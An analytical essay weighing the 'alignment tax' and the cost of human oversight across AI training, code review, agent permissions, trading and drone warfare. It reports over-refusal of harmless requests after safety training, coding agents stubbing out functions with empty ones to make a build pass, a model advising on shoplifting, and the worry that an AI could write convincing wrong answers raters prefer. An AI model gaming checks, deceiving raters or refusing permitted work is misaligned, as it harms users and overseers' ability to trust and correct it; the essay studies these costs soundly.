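*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3, which it had trained only to predict text, a stage called pretraining. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers written by contractors. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict their rankings. Finally, it used reinforcement learning to train InstructGPT to write answers that the second model scored highly.

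The largest version, with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), did worse on several older tests. With worked examples in the prompt, its score on SQuADv2, a test of questions about short passages, fell from 69.8 to 52.0 out of 100. Its score on DROP, which requires counting and comparing figures in a passage, fell from 35.3 to 27.8, and its French-to-English translation score fell from 39.9 to 26.6.

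The team then mixed pretraining text into the last step, using eight pretraining examples for each reinforcement-learning example. The SQuADv2 score recovered fully, to 69.9, while DROP reached 33.3 and translation 36.8. Without worked examples, the DROP score still fell from 27.5 to 15.2. Some of that loss may be due to style. DROP compares the model's words with a short reference answer, so a model that has learned to write full sentences loses points even when it is right. Worked examples, which show the expected format, cut the loss from 12 points to 2, which fits this explanation.

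The remedy roughly doubled the training time of the last step, so OpenAI traded a performance tax for a development tax. Even so, Ouyang and colleagues report that this step used only 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day.) In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike guesses that the development tax was 5% to 20% of GPT-3's development cost. His figure is higher because it includes the researchers' time and the contractors' pay.

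### Do larger models lose less?

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic first tried to align models with a prompt rather than by retraining them. Before each question, they put 4,600 words of invented conversations, 14 in all, with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. They tested models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. On two tests of writing Python code, the prompt made the smaller models clearly worse, apparently by confusing them, but improved the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, where the model predicts the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly reduced accuracy, by an amount that didn't depend much on model size. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger methods of alignment might still reduce performance.

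Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried a stronger method, similar to OpenAI's but with separate training to avoid harm. They found "severe" alignment taxes in small models on a wide variety of tests. The two largest models did better than before the training when given no worked examples, and equally well when given some. The training also improved models that specialised in code. They warned that people who study alignment only on small models could draw the wrong conclusions.

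OpenAI's results don't show such a clear pattern, because whether larger models had a lower alignment tax depended on the test. On DROP without worked examples, even with the pretraining mixture, the smallest InstructGPT scored 17% lower than the matching GPT-3, while the two larger ones scored about 45% lower. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, alignment raised the score by 0.3 points for the smallest model, 1.7 for the middle one and 2.6 for the largest.

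### The "safety tax" on reasoning models

Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one such model, the openly available s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. Comparing the model before and after this training suits competition arguments better than comparing raw GPT-3 with InstructGPT, because even without the refusal training, s1.1-32B is a useful product that a careless rival could sell.

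The DirectRefusal dataset contains refusals that each follow a short, fixed thought. Training a reasoning model on it cut the rate of harmful answers to harmful questions from 60.4% to 0.8%, but also cut average accuracy on three maths and science tests from 63.4% to 32.5%. That is lower than the underlying model scored before it was trained to reason. Another dataset, SafeChain, has long chains of reasoning before each refusal. Training on it lowered accuracy only to 56.3%, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the harmful questions.

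The training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight graphics processors, or about $4 to $6 at an assumed $3 per processor-hour. This alignment cost almost nothing to develop but greatly reduced performance, whereas OpenAI spent months on InstructGPT and had only small performance losses.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable if safety training came after reasoning training, but one of their results suggested a way to reduce it. A DeepSeek model lost only one point on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, when they trained it on SafeChain, a dataset whose text came from a related DeepSeek model. They suspected that examples resembling a model's own writing harm its performance less. However, this model's safety also improved less.

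Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested that idea on a smaller model, s1.1-7B. They asked the model to rewrite the safety examples in its own words, replaced failed rewrites with the originals, and trained the model on the result. With the original examples, average accuracy fell from 57.8% to 18.5%, 40.7% or 21.1%, depending on the dataset. With the rewritten ones, it fell to 48.7%, 44.1% or 42.3%, and the model still responded safely to at least 96% of harmful requests on average. Much of the loss had come from the way the original examples were written, but 9 to 16 points remained.

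Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, nearly eliminated it. At each step of training, they calculate two gradients, which are directions for adjusting the model's parameters. One, *g*ₛ, comes from the safety examples, and the other, *g*ᵣ, from maths, coding and general problems. If the two conflict, so that their product *g*ₛ · *g*ᵣ is negative, the method removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

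corrected *g*ₛ = *g*ₛ − (*g*ₛ · *g*ᵣ / |*g*ᵣ|²) × *g*ᵣ

To a first approximation, a step in the corrected direction doesn't harm reasoning. Small errors can still accumulate over many steps, but only up to a mathematical limit.

The average score on five tests fell from 65.5 to 64.8 for a 7-billion-parameter model and rose from 73.4 to 73.8 for a 14-billion-parameter one. The full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, fell from 86.6 to 85.3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The changes in the two averages are hard to distinguish from chance, because one of the five tests has only 30 problems and one more correct answer on it raises the average by 0.67 points.

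These figures may understate the tax. The smaller model's score on one of the two coding tests fell from 39.8 to 33.7, a drop its average doesn't show. Sun and colleagues also gave their models extra reasoning practice during the safety training, but they report comparisons only with the original models. A rival could give its model the same practice without the safety examples, and that model might outperform the original. When Sun and colleagues left out the practice, the 7-billion-parameter model lost another 2.5 points on a maths test and 3.6 on the same coding test.

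An average can hide even larger losses on particular tasks. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that after training on people's preferences, a model extracted information from text about as well as before and lost 3.5 points at producing structured data. Its performance on a routing task collapsed, and routing had the largest loss in all eight training runs. A business that wanted the model for routing would not use the trained version, however small the average loss.

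Reviews of the field also differ. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that the methods available by then reduced the tax but left a slight loss. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other. The newer experiments support this view, since the loss ranges from 39 points to nothing depending on how researchers train the model. But they don't confirm that larger models lose less performance. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the smallest model gained 1.5 points, the next lost 0.7 and the third gained 0.5.

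### Wrongful refusals and other safeguards

Maths tests contain hardly any questions that a cautious model would refuse, so they don't measure refusals of harmless requests, one of the drawbacks that customers complain about. Sun and colleagues measured these refusals separately, using harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of them. It refused 47.7% after safety training, and 22.3% after further training on similar harmless requests. The further training also slightly lowered the average score on two safety tests, from 99.0 to 96.1. The safety scores also suggest that the near-zero loss in reasoning was measured on the version that refused almost half of the harmless requests.

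These requests are deliberately tricky, and most customers rarely send anything like them. If 1% of a company's requests look suspicious in this way, a rise in wrong refusals from 4.7% to 22.3% means the model wrongly refuses an extra 0.18% of all requests. If half do, as might happen at a pesticide maker or a computer security firm, the figure is about 9%. The loss therefore falls heavily on a few kinds of customer, who may leave. They can't solve the problem by paying for more computing, because the model may refuse again.

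Developers can also screen requests and answers with a *classifier*, a separate model that blocks whatever looks dangerous. This doesn't change the main model or its benchmark scores, but the classifier uses computing on every request, including harmless ones. If it needs a tenth as much computing as the main model, it adds 10% to the total. A later version could use far less if a small classifier checked everything and passed only suspicious cases to the large one. If the small one adds 1% and passes on one request in twenty, the total overhead falls to 1.5%. A developer can also reduce wrongful refusals this way, by letting the small classifier flag cases but not block them.

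Keeping a model's written reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of trouble, may also reduce performance if the model would reason better in a form that people can't follow. None of these experiments compares the two. The closest evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, who reward a model when the safety analysis in its reasoning agrees with its answer. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 93.1 on a maths test with this reward and 91.8 without it, and it also did better at coding. The reward did not visibly reduce performance, but it applies only to the safety analysis, so the model could have earned it while reasoning about the maths in any form.

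### Can alignment make a model better?

Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples to follow. Labellers also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. In one example, when a user asks in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produces more story assignments, while InstructGPT writes the story. If a small aligned model can replace a large raw one, the alignment tax is strongly negative, and competition should favour alignment. Bai and colleagues similarly concluded that there is little reason to release a model without alignment training.

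But a careless rival would train its model to be helpful too, so the 85% preference doesn't show how much the rest of alignment reduces performance. InstructGPT's training put helpfulness to the user first. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, the model suggested switching bar codes and bribing an employee. Bai and colleagues also trained for harmlessness and found that it conflicted with helpfulness. Models trained to score answers only for helpfulness did worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Larger models were better at learning both.

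These methods also depend on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their work doesn't directly address problems that appear only in superhuman systems, and Leike expects current techniques to stop working on tasks that people struggle to evaluate. If an AI writes convincing but wrong answers to such questions, human raters could prefer its answers in every comparison.

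Refusal training may reduce performance only slightly for a reason that doesn't apply to harder kinds of alignment. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to make a model refuse harmful requests effectively, and they suggest that safety training mainly activates knowledge the model already has. Some of the requests are also trivial, such as one for a Spanish swear word that Huang and colleagues use as an illustration. A small performance loss from training models to refuse such requests is weak evidence about the loss from aligning an AI that can run a company for years, so that it still does what its owners want when nobody can check.

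### Would customers leave?

We can at least compare the measured taxes for today's models with the thresholds for price competition. Suppose computing makes up a fifth of the price, as in the translation example, and the company passes the whole extra cost to its customers. It would lose half its sales if alignment raised the computing per correct answer by about 74% at an elasticity of 5, or by about 18% at an elasticity of 20.

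| Model and safety training | Score before and after | Extra computing per correct answer | Sales lost at elasticity 5 | Sales lost at elasticity 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, short refusals | 57.8 to 18.5 | 212% | 83% | Over 99% |
| s1.1-32B, short refusals | 63.4 to 32.5 | 95% | 58% | 97% |
| s1.1-7B, short refusals in the model's own words | 57.8 to 48.7 | 19% | 17% | 52% |
| s1.1-32B, refusals with long reasoning | 63.4 to 56.3 | 13% | 12% | 39% |
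| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters), corrected gradients | 86.6 to 85.3 | 2% | 2% | 6% |
| DeepSeek 7-billion-parameter model, corrected gradients | 65.5 to 64.8 | 1% | 1% | 4% |

Crude safety training would ruin a company in any competitive market, but better methods exist, so the bottom two rows are a better guide to the alignment tax on a competent developer. Even at an elasticity of 20, a firm that started with half of the market and lost 6% of its sales would still have about 48% of the market. Its share would then hold steady unless the tax grew or cut into investment.

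If computing makes up half of the price instead of a fifth, the thresholds fall to about 30% and 7%, still well above the tax in the bottom two rows. Development costs could matter more. If a company spends half its budget on developing models, and alignment adds 5% to 20% to that half, as Leike guessed for InstructGPT, its total costs rise by 2.5% to 10%. Part of this increase would pay for making the model helpful, which the rival has to do too. The percentage that alignment adds should also shrink as models become more expensive to train, because most of the cost of alignment doesn't depend on the model's size.

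The calculation could be much too optimistic for AI agents, which do long jobs in many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 50-step job without a mistake 61% of the time. At 98% per step, it finishes only 36% of such jobs, so each finished job takes about 66% more computing. Losing one percentage point of accuracy per step would then cost the company 46% of its sales at an elasticity of 5. Most of the tests above consist of single questions with short answers, where a one-point loss looks negligible.

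## What does human review cost in ordinary work?

One mistake can ruin an AI agent's fifty-step job, and a person who checks the work may catch it in time. But the firm has to pay that person, the agent has to wait, and the person sometimes overrules it when it was right. Hardly anyone has measured the savings and all of the costs in the same workplace. Many studies compare people who use AI with people who don't, which says little about a rival that removes the people. (Conversions that name no source are own arithmetic.)

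### Do people improve the AI's answers?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combination scored 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) lower than the better of the two alone, with a confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.39. It scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone.

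A firm deciding whether to keep its reviewers needs to compare people and AI working together with the AI alone, and the result depends on whether the AI or people do the job better. Adding people lowered the score by 0.54 where the AI was better. Where people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, so it must have beaten the AI alone by more than that.

Two tasks from a single experiment show both effects. The AI was right 73% of the time on each. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's advice. At identifying birds in photographs, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with advice. Compared with a rival that let the AI decide alone, a firm that had people make the final decision with the AI's advice would therefore make 15% more mistakes on the hotel reviews and 63% fewer on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect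 that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at telling when to trust it. Showing people the AI's confidence, or an explanation of its answer, made no detectable difference.

The type of work mattered too. Combinations did worse by 0.27 when choosing among fixed options and better by 0.19 when creating something, such as a text or an image, although that improvement could be due to chance. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Only three experiments assigned parts of the job to people and AI in advance.

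These experiments compare overseen with unoverseen AI only on accuracy, leaving out wages and delay. They also mostly tested software that gives advice rather than agents that act. The results varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

Agents may also need people because they get stuck. Help Net Security (2026) reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that people had to intervene in over half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. If those tasks would otherwise have failed, a rival with no people would have finished fewer than half as many, and the oversight penalty for such work is still negative. But the figure doesn't show how many would have failed, or how much of the intervention was help rather than control.

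### Doubling the output of 802 programmers

Programmers usually submit new code as a *pull request*, which a colleague reads before somebody merges it into the product. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. The company's total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

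The company coped partly by reviewing more, but mostly by letting software do it. The last column combines the shares with the growth in the total:

| Kind of review | Share before | Share at the end | Number compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 9 times |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 47% | 2.9 times |
| Human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% | 1.7 times |
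| Automated AI review, with or without a human one | About 19% | About 84% | 14 times |

People commented on more pull requests than ever, yet the number that no person looked at rose ninefold. Developers merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%, and didn't have to undo merged changes any more often. The researchers see no sign of a sudden drop in quality but can't rule out slower damage, because they had no data on defects, outages or how hard the code is to maintain. The missing human comments may never have caught many serious bugs, or AI reviewers may now catch those bugs instead. A competitor would want to know which explanation is right, but the data don't show this.

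Delay was easier to measure. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than the same author's other pull requests of similar size in the same month. This need not reduce output by 20%, or at all, because a developer can work on something else while waiting. Among pull requests that received a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before AI use rose sharply, 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026. The time fell after the peak because the company sent a smaller share of its work through human review.

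The study shows that review became a bottleneck, but it has no company without human oversight for comparison, so estimating the penalty requires an assumption about reviewers' time. Suppose that commenting on 21% of pull requests takes 5% of developers' working hours. Commenting on 39%, the old share, would then take about 9%, and commenting on all of them about 24%. A rival without human reviewers could spend those hours writing code. The company would therefore be 5%, 9% or 24% behind, depending on how much review counts as keeping people in control.

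Other organisations have also reduced human review, though less evenly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappears when the analysis weights results by contributor, so a small number of prolific contributors probably account for it. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the rate fell below 30%. That group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before programmers were using agents, so AI can't explain the whole difference between fleet operators and other contributors.

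Many developers now use AI to write their code review comments. In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), between 39% and 46% of developers had AI draft comments with a person in the loop, and between 13% and 23% had it produce them on its own.

### From written code to released software

Review is only one stage where people can delay AI's work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similar one from a year earlier. Together, the tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. In four large app stores, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps did not.

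Suppose a rival without human oversight could turn all of its extra commits into releases. It would release 2.8 times as much as before AI, while the overseen firm would release 1.3 times as much, or 54% less than the rival. That is too high an estimate of the penalty for oversight. The 180% rise in commits includes work by agents that can't publish a release, and without that work the rise is 140% and the gap 46%. The people in the later stages also decide what to build and when it is ready, so their work is not all oversight. And if nobody uses the additional apps, the rival gains almost nothing by releasing them.

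Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which every stage combines the work arriving from the stage before, *x*, with human effort, *h*. If both are 1 before AI arrives, their best-fitting values give

output = (0.75 × *x*^(−3) + 0.25 × *h*^(−3))^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for missing human effort. If AI doubles the work that reaches the last stage and human effort there stays the same, output rises by 43%. If AI delivers unlimited work, output still rises by only 59%. A rival that removed the human stage and handled the doubled work would double its output. The firm that kept human review would then produce 29% less than the rival, and the gap would widen as the AI got faster.

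This result depends on holding human effort fixed. If a firm with human oversight also doubled its staff at the last stage, its output would double too, and the penalty would be the extra wages. Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised, and they fitted it to autocomplete, the earliest and simplest of the tools. Their study of developers, like the example of the company with the doubling target, shows where people slow the work down, but not how well a competitor without oversight would do.

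### One engineer and 64 agents

Some firms get much more out of a single supervisor. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another in May 2026. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who used one of its unreleased models. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once for 11 days, which cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner guesses that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

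Sumner couldn't read all the million lines that the agents added. Instead, at least two other copies of Claude searched each agent's work for faults. He checked that the faults they found were real and compared much of the old and new code himself. When something went wrong, he usually changed the agents' instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. Early on, for example, the agents interfered with each other's unsaved work, and later, when he asked them to make the program compile, they replaced some troublesome functions with empty ones. He merged the new version once it passed Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks. It introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, found evidence that Anthropic was already shipping the new version inside its programming agent, Claude Code.

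If an engineer costs $1,500 a day and reads 400 lines an hour, different amounts of human oversight would have cost roughly this much:

| Human oversight | Working days | Total cost, with computing | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $165,000 | – |
| One engineer supervising the agents | 11 | $181,500 | 10% |
| The same, plus a person reading every new line | 326 | $655,000 | 297% |

A competitor that did this job without Sumner would have saved about $16,500 but might well have ended up with a program full of empty functions, so the oversight penalty here was probably negative. However, nobody ran the agents unsupervised to check. The job also suited light supervision unusually well, because the old program and its tests defined the correct result. A firm that asks agents to design a new product has no such tests, so its supervisor would have to judge far more of the work directly.

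### Paying people to stand by

Estimates for other industries also depend on what the human reviewers are supposed to do. When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, it estimated that human oversight would cost an organisation using a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, about €5,000 to €8,000 a year. An average high-risk system would cost around €170,000, so each year of oversight would add 3% to 5% of that price.

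At €50 an hour, the Commission's figure buys 100 to 160 hours of a reviewer's time. If the system makes 100,000 decisions a year, the reviewer has four to six seconds for each. Spending five minutes on each would cost more than €400,000. The Commission's figure may be reasonable for a system that makes a few hundred decisions, or for a reviewer who checks a small sample. It was also a forecast, made before companies had today's AI or had to follow the law.

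Driverless taxis need human help only occasionally. Cruise, whose robotaxi business General Motors has since stopped funding, told CNBC in November 2023 that remote staff were helping its cars 2% to 4% of the time, and that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. An assistant who was never idle could have handled 25 to 50 cars, but several cars may need help at once. If an assistant costs $30 an hour, remote help costs $1.50 to $2 an hour per car, whereas a driver would cost $30. If the car earns $30 an hour, the assistants cost 5% to 7% of its revenue.

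By the earlier thresholds, a cost of that size could close a taxi firm with a 3% margin, but would take around a century to displace one with a 20% margin. This assumes a rival could operate without the assistants, but in 2023 a rival that tried would have had cars stuck in the road. The assistants mostly step in when a car signals for help and don't approve each turn, so their wages pay more for rescuing the AI than for controlling it.

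### When review becomes a formality

Claude Code originally asked its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the requests switched off. Users look harder at larger decisions, and reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

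People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports from an earlier Anthropic study that users with fewer than 50 sessions approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching for trouble instead of approving every step, which could be better oversight for less effort, though some may have stopped watching.

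Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for what it told them was a coding study, and replaced one permission request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people guarding their own files might do better. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing these requests with an automated check, so it had a reason to make human approval look bad.

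A quick approval is cheap, but each dangerous command stopped may be expensive. Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous and a person, paid $100 an hour, spends five seconds on each command. Reviewing all 10,000 takes 14 hours and costs about $1,400. If the person catches 13.6% of the dangerous commands, each one stopped costs about $10,000. If the person instead spent two minutes on each command and caught 90% of the dangerous ones, reviewing all 10,000 would cost about $33,000, and each additional catch would cost about $42,000. A firm that only wants to save money would therefore skip human approval if a dangerous command does less than $10,000 of damage, glance at each command if the damage is between $10,000 and $42,000, and read carefully only above that.

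At a firm in the middle group, human approval takes 14 hours per 10,000 commands, but the people there miss more than six dangerous commands out of seven. Approvals without a comment at the company with the doubling target presumably take little time too. Measuring the penalty at either firm would understate the time needed for effective control, which is what the argument for catastrophe is about. With the figures assumed here, effective control would take 24 times as long as the middle-group firm's approvals for the same commands.

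Formal approval can also reduce output considerably. Anthropic reports that business customers who switched to the automated check produce about 25% more pull requests. If the switch caused all of that increase, asking for permission had kept their output a fifth below what it could have been. If the loss stayed at that size, overseen firms would be left with about 44% of a market they had shared equally, and they would get only the poor protection that the testers provided. The true effect is probably smaller, because the customers chose to switch and the keenest users may have done so first. Their agents also still had an automated check, so the comparison measures the gain from dropping human approval, not from dropping oversight altogether.

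A firm can also have people review only the commands most likely to do harm. Spending two minutes on each of the riskiest 1% would take a little over three hours per 10,000 commands, less than a quarter of the time needed to glance at all of them. Reviewers would then catch most of the dangerous commands, provided the software that selects the 1% rarely misses one.

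## What does human control cost where seconds decide?

A software command can wait two minutes for a careful reviewer, and the firm loses two minutes of work. In missile defence or electronic trading, an approval that comes two minutes late is worthless, because the missile has already hit or somebody else has made the trade. Under the definitions used here, the loss is an autonomy premium, since only an actor that lets the machine go first can avoid it. (Calculations that name no source are own arithmetic.)

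### From a few per cent to nearly everything

Suppose a person needs ten seconds on average to recognise a threat and approve a response, with a standard deviation of two seconds. If 14 seconds are available, the person is in time 98% of the time. With ten seconds the figure is 50%, and with six it is 2%. A machine that needs a tenth of a second is in time in all three cases. The penalty for waiting for human approval, measured as the share of engagements in which the response comes too late, therefore rises from 2% to 98% as the available time falls from 14 seconds to six.

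Large numbers of attackers have a similar effect. If ten missiles arrive within 30 seconds and each approval takes five seconds, a person can approve fire on only six of them. This limit disappears if the person decides before the attack that the defence may shoot at anything that flies like a missile inside a certain area. That is still a human decision, but it covers a class of cases the person hasn't seen yet.

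### How traders gave up single decisions

In January 2005, the New York Stock Exchange still relied on human specialists, who stood on its floor and kept trading going in the shares assigned to them. The exchange took 10.1 seconds on average to fill a small order and handled 79.1% of trading in the companies it listed, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010). By October 2009, it filled small orders in 0.7 seconds on average, but its share of that trading had fallen to 25.1% as orders moved to rivals that had automated earlier.

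In the growth formula, that fall corresponds to a growth gap of about 50% a year, which would take a newcomer from 1% of a market to half in nine years. By the estimates for ordinary American firms, a 10% productivity disadvantage would take about a thousand years to produce the same shift. Speed wasn't the only cause of the fall. A rule that took effect in 2007 required trading venues to respect a better price elsewhere only if a computer could accept it immediately. This helped make slow human quotes uncompetitive, and the exchange itself survived by automating.

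Trading then became much faster than human reactions. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) studied a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York that both follow the S&P 500 share index. When one price moves before the other, the first to trade makes an almost riskless profit. The median opportunity lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and 7 thousandths in 2011, while the profit on each hardly changed. In London, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) found that six firms won more than 80% of the races to trade on such price differences, and that a typical race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person takes about a quarter of a second to react to a light, at least 25,000 times as long. A firm that had a person approve each trade would therefore win none of these races.

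Yet losing every race doesn't put most investors out of business. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, or roughly half a cent on every $100 traded. A pension fund that holds its shares for ten years barely notices that cost. An actor that requires human approval can therefore lose every time at one task and still face only a tiny penalty overall, if most of its business is something else.

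Fast trading also created a new danger. On 6 May 2010, a fund company started selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. According to a joint report by the SEC and the US futures regulator, fast traders passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. In one 14-second stretch, high-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points during the day, and a few shares sold for a cent.

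An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied and soon recovered. Many trading firms' own systems had also paused, as designed, so that staff could decide whether to resume. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those just before the crash.

Regulators added more halts afterwards. From June 2010, trading in a large company's shares paused for five minutes if their price moved 10% within five minutes. Since 2013, exchanges have stopped the whole market for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls by 7%, which happened four times in March 2020. Halts also have drawbacks, as on 24 August 2015, when nearly 1,300 of them made many funds harder to price.

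People thus gave up control of individual trades but kept control of the rules under which machines trade. A trading halt applies to every firm at once, so no firm falls behind a faster rival by obeying it. The arrangement also depends on exchanges being able to stop trading and cancel the worst trades. Two opposing armies have no comparable institution that can halt them both, and a missile strike can't be undone.

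Firms have their own reasons to limit their machines. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, one of the largest American trading firms, sent millions of unintended orders and lost over $460 million in 45 minutes. A rival bought the weakened company within a year. A person able to stop the system in the first minute would have saved Knight far more than the halt cost in lost trades.

### Defences that fire by themselves

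A radar 20 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying at a height of five metres only once it is within about 28 kilometres. If the missile travels at 300 metres a second, the crew has about a minute and a half to respond. At 850 metres a second, the crew has about half a minute, and the missile crosses the last 1.5 kilometres in under two seconds. Navies therefore give their last line of defence an automatic mode. The American Phalanx gun can find, track and shoot at an incoming missile without anyone approving the shot.

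Tanks have even less time. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres away arrives in about a third of a second, so a system such as Israel's Trophy, which shoots down such grenades, would be useless if the crew had to approve each shot. The crew still decides when to switch it on. Requiring approval for each shot carries the largest possible penalty for these weapons, but they defend a small area against objects that hardly anyone would want to spare. They therefore give little evidence of the penalty for letting people decide whom to attack.

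### What terminal guidance adds in Ukraine

Most evidence on attacking weapons comes from Ukraine. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, claims that drones now carry out over 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). The most common are small first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers into the target using video from an onboard camera. Both armies jam the radio link, often in the last few hundred metres of the flight. With *terminal guidance*, the pilot picks a target on the screen and software steers the drone the rest of the way, even if the link fails.

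The best-known estimate of its value is in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, by Kateryna Bondar at CSIS, a research institute in Washington. The paper puts the success rate at around 10% to 20% without autonomous navigation and 70% to 80% with it. The figures come from interviewees at several Ukrainian military organisations and companies, who agreed on them, rather than from a trial, and some of those companies may sell the technology. The paper calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, but its ranges imply between 3.5 and 8 times. Highly skilled pilots already succeed 30% to 50% of the time, so for them the gain would be between 1.4 and 2.7 times.

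*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) gives figures from the records of a former Slovak officer who flew with a Ukrainian team for six months. The team hit the target on 43% of its sorties and lost another 31% to enemy jamming. If guidance had saved every jammed drone, and those drones had hit as often as the rest, the hit rate would have risen to 62%, an improvement of less than half. The gain could be larger if guidance also corrected pilots' errors, or smaller, because guidance can't help if jamming breaks the link before the pilot has found the target. The team also flew mostly against targets that another weapon had already struck.

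Jamming has another remedy, which keeps the pilot in control to the end. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable that nobody can jam. Jajcay puts their price at about twice that of a radio drone of similar range, and the materials for one of his team's sorties at about $500. A guidance module costs $50 to $100, according to CSIS. On the assumption that the cable and the module each save all the drones lost to jamming, the costs per hit compare as follows:

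| Drone | Hit rate | Cost per sortie | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio link, pilot steers to the end | 43% | $500 | $1,160 |
| Radio link, software steers after the pilot picks the target | 62% | $600 | $960 |
| Fibre-optic cable, pilot steers to the end | 62% | $1,000 | $1,600 |

Keeping a human at the controls would then make each hit cost about two-thirds more than letting software finish the flight. That is a heavy penalty for an army short of money, but far from total. This estimate may be too low, since cables snag on obstacles and make drones harder to fly.

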